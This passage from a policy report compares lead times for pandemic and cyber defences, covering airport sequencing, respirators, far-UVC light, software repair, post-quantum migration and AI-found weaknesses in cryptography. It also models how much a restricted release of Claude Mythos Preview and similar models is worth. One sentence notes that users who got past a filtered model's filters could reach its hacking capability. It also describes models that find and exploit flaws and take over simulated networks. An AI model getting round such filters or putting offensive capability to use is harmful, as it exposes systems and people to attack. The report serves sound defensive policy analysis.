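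The comparison with Omicron probably exaggerates how fast a deadlier virus would spread. By late 2021, many people were vaccinated and tired of precautions. They would take far more care to avoid a disease that killed a third of its victims. But even in a strict lockdown, some people have to deliver food and run the power stations, and they would still meet others.

A late vaccine is still well worth having. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines saved 20 million lives in 2021 alone. Esvelt supports building fast vaccine factories around the world, but he argues that a country also needs protections that work from the first day. Progress toward faster vaccines has been mixed. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million in total, on mRNA vaccines, which developers can design very quickly.

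### Monitoring all the genetic material in a sample

An ordinary virus test looks for a genetic sequence chosen in advance, so it will miss a virus nobody has thought of. *Metagenomic monitoring* means sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. Technicians collect wastewater or air filters from airports and aircraft, then extract and sequence the DNA and RNA. A computer looks for short fragments that grow exponentially more common over time. Every pandemic grows exponentially at some stage, so the method should detect a new virus even if it causes no visible symptoms and resembles nothing in the databases.

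The method is expensive because nearly all of the material is harmless. If one fragment in a hundred million comes from the new virus, a laboratory that sequences a billion fragments will find about ten, which is barely enough to notice and too few to show a trend. Comparing sites helps because an unfamiliar fragment that appears in several airports is suspicious even while it is still rare in each. Once researchers know the sequence, they can map how far the virus has spread with ordinary targeted tests, which are much more sensitive.

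In 2022 Esvelt estimated that monitoring all 328 official points of entry to the United States would cost under $1 billion a year. A basic network covering the world's main air hubs might cost only tens of millions, and he expected both figures to fall as sequencing became cheaper. He gave no timetable. The machines and sampling methods already exist, so a few airports could start within months. A national network would probably take one to three years.

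By 2025, SecureBio was running a pilot that sequenced wastewater from several American cities without choosing targets in advance, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was piloting tests of wastewater from some international flights, mainly for known pathogens. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is also due to work on detection. These efforts do not yet amount to the global network that Esvelt proposed.

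Governments also have to be persuaded to act on an alarm. Gopal and colleagues ask whether a government would take politically difficult action against a virus that had put nobody in hospital and worried only scientists. They suggest having trusted experts ready to assess such a warning. This costs less than the sequencing but may be harder to arrange.

### Protective equipment for essential workers

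Most essential workers have nothing better than an N95 mask, which in theory blocks 95 per cent of small particles. Gopal and colleagues report that these masks actually block 79 to 90 per cent of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57 to 86 per cent when worn loosely.

Esvelt wants a better version of the powered respirator, in which a battery-driven pump pushes filtered air into a mask. He uses measles to show how much it would have to filter out. A patient might breathe out more than 100 infectious doses a minute, which stay in the air for well over an hour and a half, so someone sharing a small room could be exposed to as many as 10,000. By the figures above, a correctly worn N95 would let through at least 1,000 of them. Esvelt calculates that a powered respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six, and that germicidal lights inside it could inactivate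 those. He warns that such estimates are highly imprecise, but the difference between the two masks is so large that the powered respirator would still come out ahead even if the estimates were well off.

The filter is the easier part of the respirator to design. The respirator also has to be comfortable enough to wear for a whole shift, work for people with no training, let the wearer drink, and come off without spreading virus from its surface to the wearer's face. It should also leave the face visible. Above all, workers have to trust it, or they will stay at home.

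In the United States, the people who provide food, water, energy and policing make up 4.6 per cent of the population. Adding healthcare and critical manufacturing raises the share to just over 10 per cent. Esvelt estimates that stockpiling equipment for a seventh of the population, and arranging to distribute it, would cost less than $300 a person. If he means each person who gets a respirator, the total for the United States would be about $15 billion.

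Handing out the equipment should take days if a country has a stockpile and a list of who needs it. Building the stockpile would take several years, since a company first has to design the respirator and prove that it works. Esvelt thinks this requires no fundamental advance, but he expects governments to have to pay for it because private demand is probably too small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found preparations of this general kind uneven and largely untested.

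### Cleaning the air

Clean air protects even people who have not heard about an outbreak or do not believe in it. Ventilation is the established way to clean indoor air. An aircraft cabin gets more than 20 changes of air an hour, and passengers were considerably safer from COVID-19 there than in other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that standard is expensive and often noisy.

Ultraviolet light can kill pathogens without moving the air. Conventional germicidal lamps can damage skin and eyes, so they have to shine above people's heads, which works only under a high ceiling. Far-UVC, light with a wavelength of 200 to 230 nanometres, seems to avoid this damage. Proteins absorb it so strongly that it doesn't get past the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye. Viruses and bacteria are much smaller than human cells and have no such layer to protect them.

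Esvelt reports that each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre removes about 90 per cent of the remaining pathogens. Exposure limits determine how quickly the lamps can deliver that dose. In 2022 an American industrial safety body allowed 478 millijoules per square centimetre of skin a day. Spread evenly over eight hours, this is about one millijoule a minute, so the lamps would remove 90 per cent of pathogens in one to two minutes. The main international body allowed only 23 millijoules a day, so the same reduction would take 20 to 40 minutes.

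Even the higher limit may not be enough when two people are talking face to face and one has something as contagious as measles. Esvelt suggests protecting the other person would take a millijoule every second, 60 times the average rate under the American limit. He proposes lights that switch on only when they detect speech, a cough or a sneeze, which would keep the total dose down because most people talk for less than two hours a day.

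The safety evidence was good but thin. Hairless mice prone to skin cancer showed no effects after 66 weeks of regular exposure, and a human volunteer exposed to many times the American daily limit had only slight bronzing of the skin. Nobody had yet tested lifetime exposure to the lamps or directly measured how many infections they prevent in people. Esvelt proposed installing the lamps at many sites of the same organisation, turning on a random half, and comparing infections over a year. Research was still at a fairly early stage in 2025, when the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity published a plan for settling the questions about safety and effectiveness.

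Esvelt expects employers to pay for the lights, because ordinary infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker a year. That is optimistic at 2022 prices of $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres. If ten people work in that space, infections cost about $20,000 a year, so the lights would have to prevent at least half of them to break even. They would break even more easily in crowded rooms. Cheap LEDs would change this calculation, but in 2022 far-UVC LEDs had to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete. Even once they did, owners would fit them gradually as they built and refurbished, so covering most shared buildings would probably take more than a decade.

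These safeguards have to be ready before a dangerous biological technique spreads. Esvelt cites an analysis in which a typical advance from a leading laboratory reached other laboratories after one year, undergraduates after five, and high school students after 12 or 13. If a dangerous technique followed that schedule, a country that started at once could have monitoring and respirators before undergraduates could use the technique, but probably not germicidal light in most buildings. If the danger came from a newly published virus sequence instead, there would be no such delay.

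### From finding a software flaw to installing the repair

Software makers can repair a flaw within days, but the repair protects only those who install it. Someone first has to find and confirm the flaw. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details only after a set time, often 90 days, or once a repair is ready. The maker reproduces the problem, writes a repair, checks that it doesn't break anything else, and releases it. If the flaw is in a library, a piece of code that other programs reuse, the makers of those programs have to release new versions too. The organisations that run the software then have to test and install the new version.

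Releasing a repair also alerts attackers to the flaw. They can compare the old and new versions to work out how to attack anyone who has not updated. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, repaired a serious flaw. The American credit agency Equifax did not install the repair on one of its systems. In May attackers used the flaw to break into that system and stole the personal details of about 147 million people.

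AI can speed up the search for flaws and help to write repairs. It helps much less when a hospital can't switch off its scanners to install repairs, or when a device's maker has gone out of business. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can install repairs, the number of known but unrepaired flaws grows, and attackers learn about another flaw from each new repair. A burst of discoveries can therefore make organisations that are slow to install repairs less safe for a while.

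### Removing whole classes of flaws

Developers can also prevent flaws from arising. Many of the most dangerous ones are memory errors. For example, a program may set aside space for 100 characters but receive 200, and the extra ones overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can sometimes take control of the program. The widely used languages C and C++ rely on the programmer to prevent such errors, while *memory-safe languages* prevent them automatically. Java checks each memory access while the program runs, and Rust rejects most such mistakes before the program can run.

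Companies can benefit from changing languages without first rewriting billions of lines of old code, which could take decades. For Android, its phone software, Google mostly left the old code alone and wrote more and more of the new code in memory-safe languages. In 2024 it reported that memory errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24 per cent. Improving the new code had a large effect in about five years because new code tends to contain the most undiscovered flaws. A memory-safe language does not prevent other kinds of mistake, such as forgetting to check a password.

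*Formal verification* goes further than testing because it covers every possible input to a program, not just the ones a tester tries. The developer writes down a property in precise mathematical terms, for example that the program never reads outside its own memory, and a proof-checking program confirms each step of the argument that the property always holds. If the proof passes, no attacker can find an input that violates the property, however good their AI model is.

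Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took experts 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic describes this work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

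The proofs are narrower than the word "verified" may suggest. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they do only one thing at a time. It doesn't cover longer inputs or other kinds of flaw. A proof also can't show that the property it proves is the right one, and it normally depends on the hardware working as described. Still, the project removes much of the reason hardly anybody used to verify ordinary software. More of the time will now go to deciding what to prove and getting the verified versions into use.

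### The weaknesses found in current cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement, published by OpenAI, that some of the cryptographic methods behind internet security are weaker than people had thought. Each company had discovered this independently during tests of models it had not yet released. The problem lies in the mathematics itself, so even a program that implements it perfectly is affected, and software makers can't fix it with an ordinary update.

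Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which has two main uses. *Key establishment* lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, which they use to encrypt their messages. A *digital signature* proves who sent a message or software update and that nobody has altered it. Both rely on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow for today's computers to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. A large quantum computer, if someone builds one, could reverse the calculations behind the methods now in common use. Cryptographers have therefore designed *post-quantum cryptography*, which relies on different mathematical problems. The US standards institute NIST published its first standards for it in 2024.

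The companies say the newly found weaknesses do not affect those standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government before announcing them. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It advised operators to isolate and monitor any system they cannot upgrade immediately.

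The companies have not said which algorithms are weak, how the attacks work, how much easier they make breaking a key, or exactly when the models found them. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the Americans briefed, confirmed to *The Record* that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed on the discovery, that it was a big deal, and that he could not yet give all the details.

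Secrecy hinders defenders less here than it would with an ordinary flaw. Fixing an ordinary flaw requires knowing what it is, and the fix then reveals it to others. In this case the replacement already exists, and people can install it without learning what is wrong with the old algorithm. But outsiders can't tell which systems to move first, or whether the official deadlines are soon enough. They have to rely on the two companies and on governments, whose intelligence agencies have their own interest in broken cryptography.

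The companies have also restricted access to the findings inside their own organisations. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, they are adding safeguards to commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone attack widely used cryptography. This restriction is temporary, like the ones on Mythos, but the weaknesses have always existed, so another laboratory or a government may find them, or may already have done so.

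### Is the replacement sound?

Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published papers that made the new standards look slightly less safe. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that the papers, based on work by an internal Claude model, include a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The joint statement says that these papers are unrelated to the withheld weaknesses, though some news reports conflated the two.

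A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that at the key sizes people use, the new attack would take far more computing than the best known attacks, which are also impractical. It outperforms them only on much larger versions of the problem. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel expects others to improve the attack soon, and that nobody knows whether the improvements could ever threaten the real standards.

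Two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium unexpectedly broke SIKE, an earlier candidate for a post-quantum standard. Their attack, which did not need a quantum computer, took 62 minutes, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*

The panel still advises organisations to switch to the new algorithms. The old ones are known to be vulnerable to quantum computers, and some now have a second weakness that nobody will describe, while the new ones have at most a theoretical problem. The panel recommends hybrid systems, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. It also wants NIST to standardise more kinds of algorithm, even if they are less efficient. Organisations can prepare for the next surprise through *crypto-agility*, building systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm without rebuilding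 everything around it.

### Why the change takes years

Each application and device may contain its own copy of the cryptography, so an organisation has to find and update many separate pieces. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that on some devices it may be impossible to update the code that checks whether the basic software is genuine, in which case the owner has to buy new hardware. The hardest part to change may be public-key infrastructure, the system of certificates that confirms who owns which key. American officials say changing it can take a decade or more, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Federal Agencies Are Stepping Up for the Quantum Security Transition* (2026).

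It may already be too late to protect some secrets. Spies can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until they can read them, and the NSA says that adversaries are doing so. The cryptography researcher Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Some secrets will come out too soon if x + y > z, where x is the number of years the information must stay secret, y is the number of years until an organisation finishes changing its systems, and z is the number of years until somebody can break the old ones. Suppose medical records must stay private for 20 years, the change takes four years, and an attack becomes possible in ten. A record sent just before the change finishes must stay secret until year 24 but becomes readable in year 10. Finishing a year earlier would protect the records sent during that year, but not those that spies have already copied.

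Signatures are less urgent to replace, because an attacker can't forge one until the attack exists. This may be why the American deadlines allow an extra year for them. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, covers the federal systems that would do the most damage if they failed. It also starts work on a rule that would require government contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. A budget office memo gives the remaining federal systems until 2035, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes the separate rules for national security systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports British targets.

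| Who | What has to change | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 | Otto |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 | OpenAI |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 | Otto |
| EU critical infrastructure | Complete change | 2030 | Techzine |
| Most important US federal systems | Key establishment, then signatures | End of 2030, end of 2031 | White House |
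| Other US federal systems | Complete change | 2035 | FedScoop |
| Large British organisations | A plan, then the complete change | 2028, 2035 | Infosecurity Magazine |

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own change several years from now, but have moved the date to the first half of 2027. Because they know what the weaknesses are, the new date suggests that they consider later dates too risky, although they also have newer systems and more money than most organisations. Governments set their deadlines of 2030 and later with quantum computers in mind, before the companies announced their findings. Even before the announcement, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "too late. Way too late." If another laboratory finds the withheld weaknesses by the end of 2027, the most important federal systems may still be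 three years from finishing the change to how they establish keys.

### Lead times compared

The times below are measured from the decision to start. Several protections need others to be in place first. The dates for cryptography are official targets, which organisations may miss. Where the table gives no past case or official target, the figure is a rough judgement.

| Lead time | Protection | What the estimate rests on |
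|---|---|---|
| **Weeks** | Installing a finished software repair | Days to weeks, if the operator can restart the system |
| | Isolating computers that can't be upgraded | Weeks for a well-run organisation |
| | Giving essential workers respirators | Days, but only from an existing stockpile |
| **Years** | Vaccinating a billion people | 586 days for COVID-19; the US goal for its own residents is 130 |
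| | Metagenomic monitoring at a country's main airports | One to three years |
| | Designing and stockpiling better respirators | Two to five years |
| | Writing most new code in memory-safe languages | About five years for a large effect on Android |
| | Moving the most important US federal systems to post-quantum cryptography | Four to five years from December 2026 |
| **A decade or more** | Replacing public-key infrastructure | American officials' estimate |
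| | Far-UVC light in most shared buildings | Needs safety trials, cheaper lamps and gradual installation |
| | Rewriting or verifying most existing software | Decades at the old pace; AI may shorten this considerably |

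## How much is a restriction of a given length worth?

A simple model can illustrate how much a restriction is worth if it lasts one, two or five years. The model's inputs are invented, so comparisons between its results are more informative than the results themselves.

Let N be the number of people with access and p the chance that any one of them attempts an attack in a given year. Screening stops a share s of the attacks, and lasting safeguards stop a share d of the rest. Then:

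expected attacks per year = N × p × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

Suppose 1,000 people have access during the restriction and 100,000 afterwards, and p is 1 in 100,000. Screening stops half of the attacks during the restriction and none later. The safeguards stop no attacks at first, but improve at a constant rate until they stop 90 per cent after five years, and then stay there. They improve at the same rate with or without a restriction.

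Without a restriction, 100,000 users produce one attack a year at the start and 0.1 a year by the end, for a total of 2.75 over five years. With a two-year restriction, the 1,000 screened users produce less than 0.01 attacks while it lasts. By the time the capability spreads, safeguards stop 36 per cent of attacks, so users produce 1.11 attacks over the remaining three years, for a five-year total of about 1.12.

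| Length of restriction | Attacks in five years, with safeguards | Attacks in five years, without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.00 |
| 1 year | 1.84 | 4.01 |
| 2 years | 1.12 | 3.01 |
| 3 years | 0.57 | 2.02 |
| 4 years | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 5 years | 0.01 | 0.03 |

If people are building safeguards, each extra year of restriction is worth less than the one before. The first year prevents 0.91 attacks and the fifth only 0.19, because by then the safeguards would stop most attacks anyway.

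In the model, a two-year restriction prevents 1.99 attacks even if nobody uses the time to build safeguards, which is more than the 1.63 it prevents when safeguards are improving. But without safeguards, attacks continue indefinitely at one a year after the restriction ends, compared with 0.1 a year if people had built them. An unused restriction postpones the harm, which is worth a good deal to the people who would have been harmed in those two years.

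For a capability that could devastate civilisation, the chance of at least one attack matters more than the average number of attacks. If attacks are independent, that chance is 1 − e^(−total), where total is the expected number of attacks over the period. Over five years, it is 94 per cent with no restriction and 67 per cent with a two-year restriction. A five-year restriction lowers it to about 1 per cent, but after the restriction ends, the chance of an attack would still be nearly one in ten every year, even with the finished safeguards. With these inputs, a short restriction helps a lot if society can recover from the attacks, but it gives far too little protection if a single attack could be devastating.

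### Small numbers do most of the work

During the restriction, the rate of attacks is 200 times lower than it would be without it. Having fewer users accounts for a factor of 100, and screening them for a factor of two. If the authorities gave 1,000 people access without screening them, the five-year total would rise only from 1.12 to 1.13. If they let in all 100,000 and screened them equally well for two years, the total would be 1.93.

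This comparison somewhat understates the value of screening, because people who want to attack will try to get into the small group. But even if its members were ten times as likely to attack as everybody else, the total would be only 1.19. Screening also helps keep the group small, since a rule that admits only people with a suitable job and a good reason excludes almost everyone before anybody judges their character.

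Judging applicants' character works badly when there are many of them. Suppose that 100,000 people apply, one of them is dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous people while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless ones. The test will probably catch the dangerous applicant, but it will also reject about 1,000 harmless people. False alarms would outnumber correct ones unless the test wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless person in 110,000. With 1,000 applicants, the same test would reject about ten harmless people, few enough for someone to investigate each case properly.

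*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Academies, 2002) found the same difficulty with the lie detectors that US agencies use to screen their staff for spies. Either too many loyal employees fail the test or too many serious threats pass it. The report also warned that agencies trusted the test more than the evidence justified, which could give them a false sense of security.

### A stopping rule

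Restrictions also have costs, such as research that honest users can't do. Let C be the cost of one year of restriction and H the harm from one attack, measured in the same units. When safeguards stop a share d of attacks, keeping the restriction for a little longer prevents attacks at a yearly rate of 0.995 × (1 − d). (The 0.995 is the one attack a year from 100,000 users minus the 0.005 from 1,000 screened ones.) The restriction is therefore worth keeping as long as

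0.995 × (1 − d) × H > C

| Yearly cost of the restriction | When to end it |
|---|---|
| More than one attack | Never start |
| Three quarters of an attack | After 1.4 years |
| Half an attack | After 2.8 years |
| A quarter of an attack | After 4.2 years |
| Less than a tenth of an attack | Keep it as long as it works |

The right time to end the restriction depends on how complete the safeguards are, so a date chosen at the start will be wrong if work on them runs late. If nobody builds any safeguards, d stays at zero and the benefit never falls. Under the rule, the restriction should then continue indefinitely, and it ends only when the capability spreads anyway.

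A fixed date puts pressure on the people building the safeguards, an advantage that this rule ignores. Arora, Telang and Xu's *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) analyses how long the secret period in coordinated disclosure should last, since its length affects how fast the software's maker works. The best deadline leaves enough time for a repair but still makes the company hurry. By the same reasoning, if software companies expect the authorities to extend a restriction whenever safeguards are late, they have less reason to finish on time. One compromise is to set a date in advance and allow an extension only for a named safeguard that is nearly ready.

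### Starting on the safeguards earlier

In the model, people start building safeguards when the capability appears. If they start a year earlier and there is no restriction, the five-year total falls from 2.75 to 1.94. A one-year restriction without the early start lowers it to 1.84, and doing both lowers it to 1.21. Toner's two ways of lengthening the adaptation buffer, earlier forecasts and slower spread, are therefore worth about the same here. Unlike a restriction, an early start doesn't keep the technology from honest users, but it wastes money if the forecast is wrong.

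Safeguards mainly need to arrive before the capability spreads. Whether that happens by speeding them up or delaying the capability matters less. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) applies this thinking to technology policy in general, developing an idea of Bostrom's. It proposes delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies protect people from the harm, as a respirator does. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, for example by having a DNA synthesiser check each sequence before making it. Substitutes do the same job with less risk. The paper models the approach on climate policy, in which governments have promoted low-emission technologies to replace dirtier ones.

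This approach requires someone to predict what a technology will do and to influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, they think delay may be difficult unless the field is led by a single developer or a few that coordinate. The best hacking models roughly met this condition in spring 2026, but DNA synthesis does not, since dozens of companies in several countries sell it. An early version of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can still be useful when a harmful technology has already spread widely. This is also true in the small model, where each improvement in d, whenever it comes, lowers the rate of attacks.

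### When the assumptions fail

So far we have assumed that the restriction holds for its full length and doesn't affect how fast people build safeguards. In the next table, we change these assumptions one at a time.

| Case | Attacks in five years | Yearly rate at the end of year five |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.75 | 0.10 |
| Two-year restriction, as before | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| The capability leaks to everyone after one year | 1.84 | 0.10 |
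| Early access doubles the speed of building safeguards during the restriction | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Complacency halves that speed during the restriction | 1.66 | 0.28 |
| Work on safeguards starts only when the capability spreads | 2.20 | 0.46 |

**Leaks.** A leak to everyone shortens the restriction. A leak to a few capable attackers is harder to model, because it doesn't raise N by much but may give the capability to the most dangerous attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding an AI model delays only those who can't get something similar another way. A state or a rich criminal group may steal the model, train a copy on its answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent, while a volunteer who maintains free software often can't do any of these.

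Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute. Restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage over defenders without access if the attackers find substitutes faster. In Commey's illustrative baseline, these attackers take about 1.05 years on average and the defenders 1.43. In the extreme case, an enemy state already has an equivalent model, so the restriction hinders defenders but not that state. Its benefit then comes only from stopping other people, mainly opportunists who would never have found a substitute by themselves.

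Giving selected defenders the model first helps only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts T years, the chance of success is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

Suppose defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, so that μ is 0.5 and λ is 4. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and a longer one hardly helps, because the chance of success cannot exceed one in nine. With Commey's baseline figures, in which defenders take about five months and attackers about a year, the same head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. Helping defenders work faster can therefore raise the chance of success more than extending the restriction does.

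Commey also compares four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the model openly at once, with safeguards that a skilled user can remove, does best in 44 per cent of them. A head start for defenders followed by open release does best in 31 per cent, indefinite control in 18 per cent, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These figures are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of values Commey allowed for each assumption. Indefinite control does best in 8 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32 per cent when they are wide. The comparison is more useful for identifying what to measure before a release than as an argument for any of the four policies.

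Some safeguards need early access because defenders build them with the restricted capability itself. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race over software flaws, with weekly rounds. The defender has to find, repair and test a flaw, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install the repair. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive one from the repair. Because the attacker has fewer steps, giving both sides a better AI model at the same time doesn't make defenders safer overall. In this race, attacks become about a quarter more frequent as the shared AI model improves from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview.

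If defenders get Mythos Preview 24 weeks before attackers do, attacks fall back to about their old frequency. Withholding it from both sides gives defenders no head start, which is a reason to prefer a trusted-access programme to keeping a model entirely secret.

The best length is 24 weeks in the main version of the game, which has two flaws, and 12 weeks in the version with one flaw. In both versions, the best length gets shorter as the cost of delay rises. None of these numbers should guide an actual release, because the researchers chose the cost of delay from the range in which the best length was neither zero nor the maximum, and they estimated the models' abilities by asking an AI model to play five different security experts.

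Some direct evidence also suggests that early access speeds up defensive work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that companies with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without it.

Some safeguards come only after a technology is widely used and its dangers have become common. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish proactive adaptation, which anticipates harm, from reactive adaptation, which responds to it. They illustrate adaptation over time with road safety in Britain, where collisions with pedestrians rose and later fell, the fall being partly due to speed limits and safety campaigns.

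Openness can also bring in more people to help with defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and learning about them prompts programmers to fix them. An army gains much less by publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it. Instructions for a deadlier virus seem closer to the minefield map, since few of the people who read them could contribute a defence.

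A restriction achieves very little when safeguards have to wait for the capability to spread. In the table, it prevents 0.55 attacks over five years, but the net number prevented falls to 0.19 by the end of year seven, when the late safeguards are finished. The restriction delays the sequence of events by two years, so it ultimately prevents only two years of attacks at the final low rate. Exercises and simulated attacks might reduce this problem by giving defenders some of the experience of a real attack while access is still limited.

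A restriction that seems to be working may make governments complacent about the danger, so that they postpone spending on safeguards. The National Academies had a similar fear that faith in lie detectors would make agencies less careful. If governments build safeguards at half speed for two years, the restriction is still better than no restriction. But if complacency permanently left safeguards stopping 70 per cent of attacks instead of 90, the extra 0.2 attacks a year would cancel the restriction's benefit about eight years after the end of year five.

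### When attackers and defenders both improve

The model also assumes that safeguards steadily improve while attackers stay the same. But the same AI can help both sides, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tools for detecting software flaws may also help people exploit them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that, for software flaws, more investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

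Suppose a program has V unknown flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. If the attacker puts in A units of effort and the defender puts in D, with neither above V, the attacker ends up with A × (V − D) / V usable flaws on average.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
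| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use, until the defender has found nearly all the flaws. The attacker is therefore most dangerous when both sides have made a moderate effort, and a restriction can get defenders past that range before attackers reach it. If the defender's effort rises to 8 while the attacker's is still 2, the attacker has only 0.4 usable flaws.

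The calculation leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Defenders are better off only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The calculation also assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders.

Defenders also have to make the effort to improve their security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that leading technology companies can be expected to invest in security, but other organisations may not. A hospital, for example, may do nothing while attackers improve, however much others invest. Even a defender who invests and starts with an advantage may lose it. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who can use AI to weaken a defender's AI as well as to strengthen their own attacks. In this model, the more a defender relies on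 AI, the more an attacker gains from improving.

More investment doesn't always favour defenders in the end, but Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it to if defenders can eventually cover every point an attacker might use, and if full coverage of a point defeats an attack there. Missile defence probably fails the first condition, because enough interceptors to block every path would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, an average of one missile gets through when ten are fired at ten interceptors, and ten get through when a hundred are fired at a hundred.

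Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI models might pose an unacceptable risk in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. Vaccines look more like the missile case, because each new virus needs its own. Respirators and clean indoor air are more promising because they work against almost any airborne virus, and the number of essential workers to equip and shared buildings to fit is limited. For biology, a restriction is likely to be worth much more if governments use the time to put these general protections in place than if they try to prepare a separate vaccine for every possible virus.

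## What did the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview achieve?

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a real case to compare with these models. The restriction had a fairly clear start and end, and Anthropic published figures on what defenders repaired during it.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CSIS, the model had independently found and exploited zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. It could also combine several flaws into one attack. Only members of Project Glasswing could use it, and by May there were about 50.

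AISI's tests supported much of Anthropic's description. R&D World reports that the first version AISI tested took over the 32-step simulated network in three of ten attempts. A later version did so in six, and became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Nobody was defending these networks, which made them easier targets. AISI concluded only that the model can exploit systems with weak security, and planned harder tests with active monitoring and a defender who responds.

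### How long the window lasted

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The public could therefore download the model from about 28 August, 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

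Both dates are open to argument. The capability existed before 7 April, since Anthropic wrote in May that it had been scanning software with the model for "the last few months". The window may also have closed before 28 August, because Anthropic released Fable 5, a filtered model of the same class, on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement. Anyone who could get past its filters could use the capability without waiting for Z.ai's model. Z.ai's previous model did not close the window, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its hacking skills as only level with those of Claude Opus 4.6.

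In May, Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose team had tested Mythos, forecast that organisations had three to five months before attacks built with AI "start to become the new norm". That period ends between August and October.

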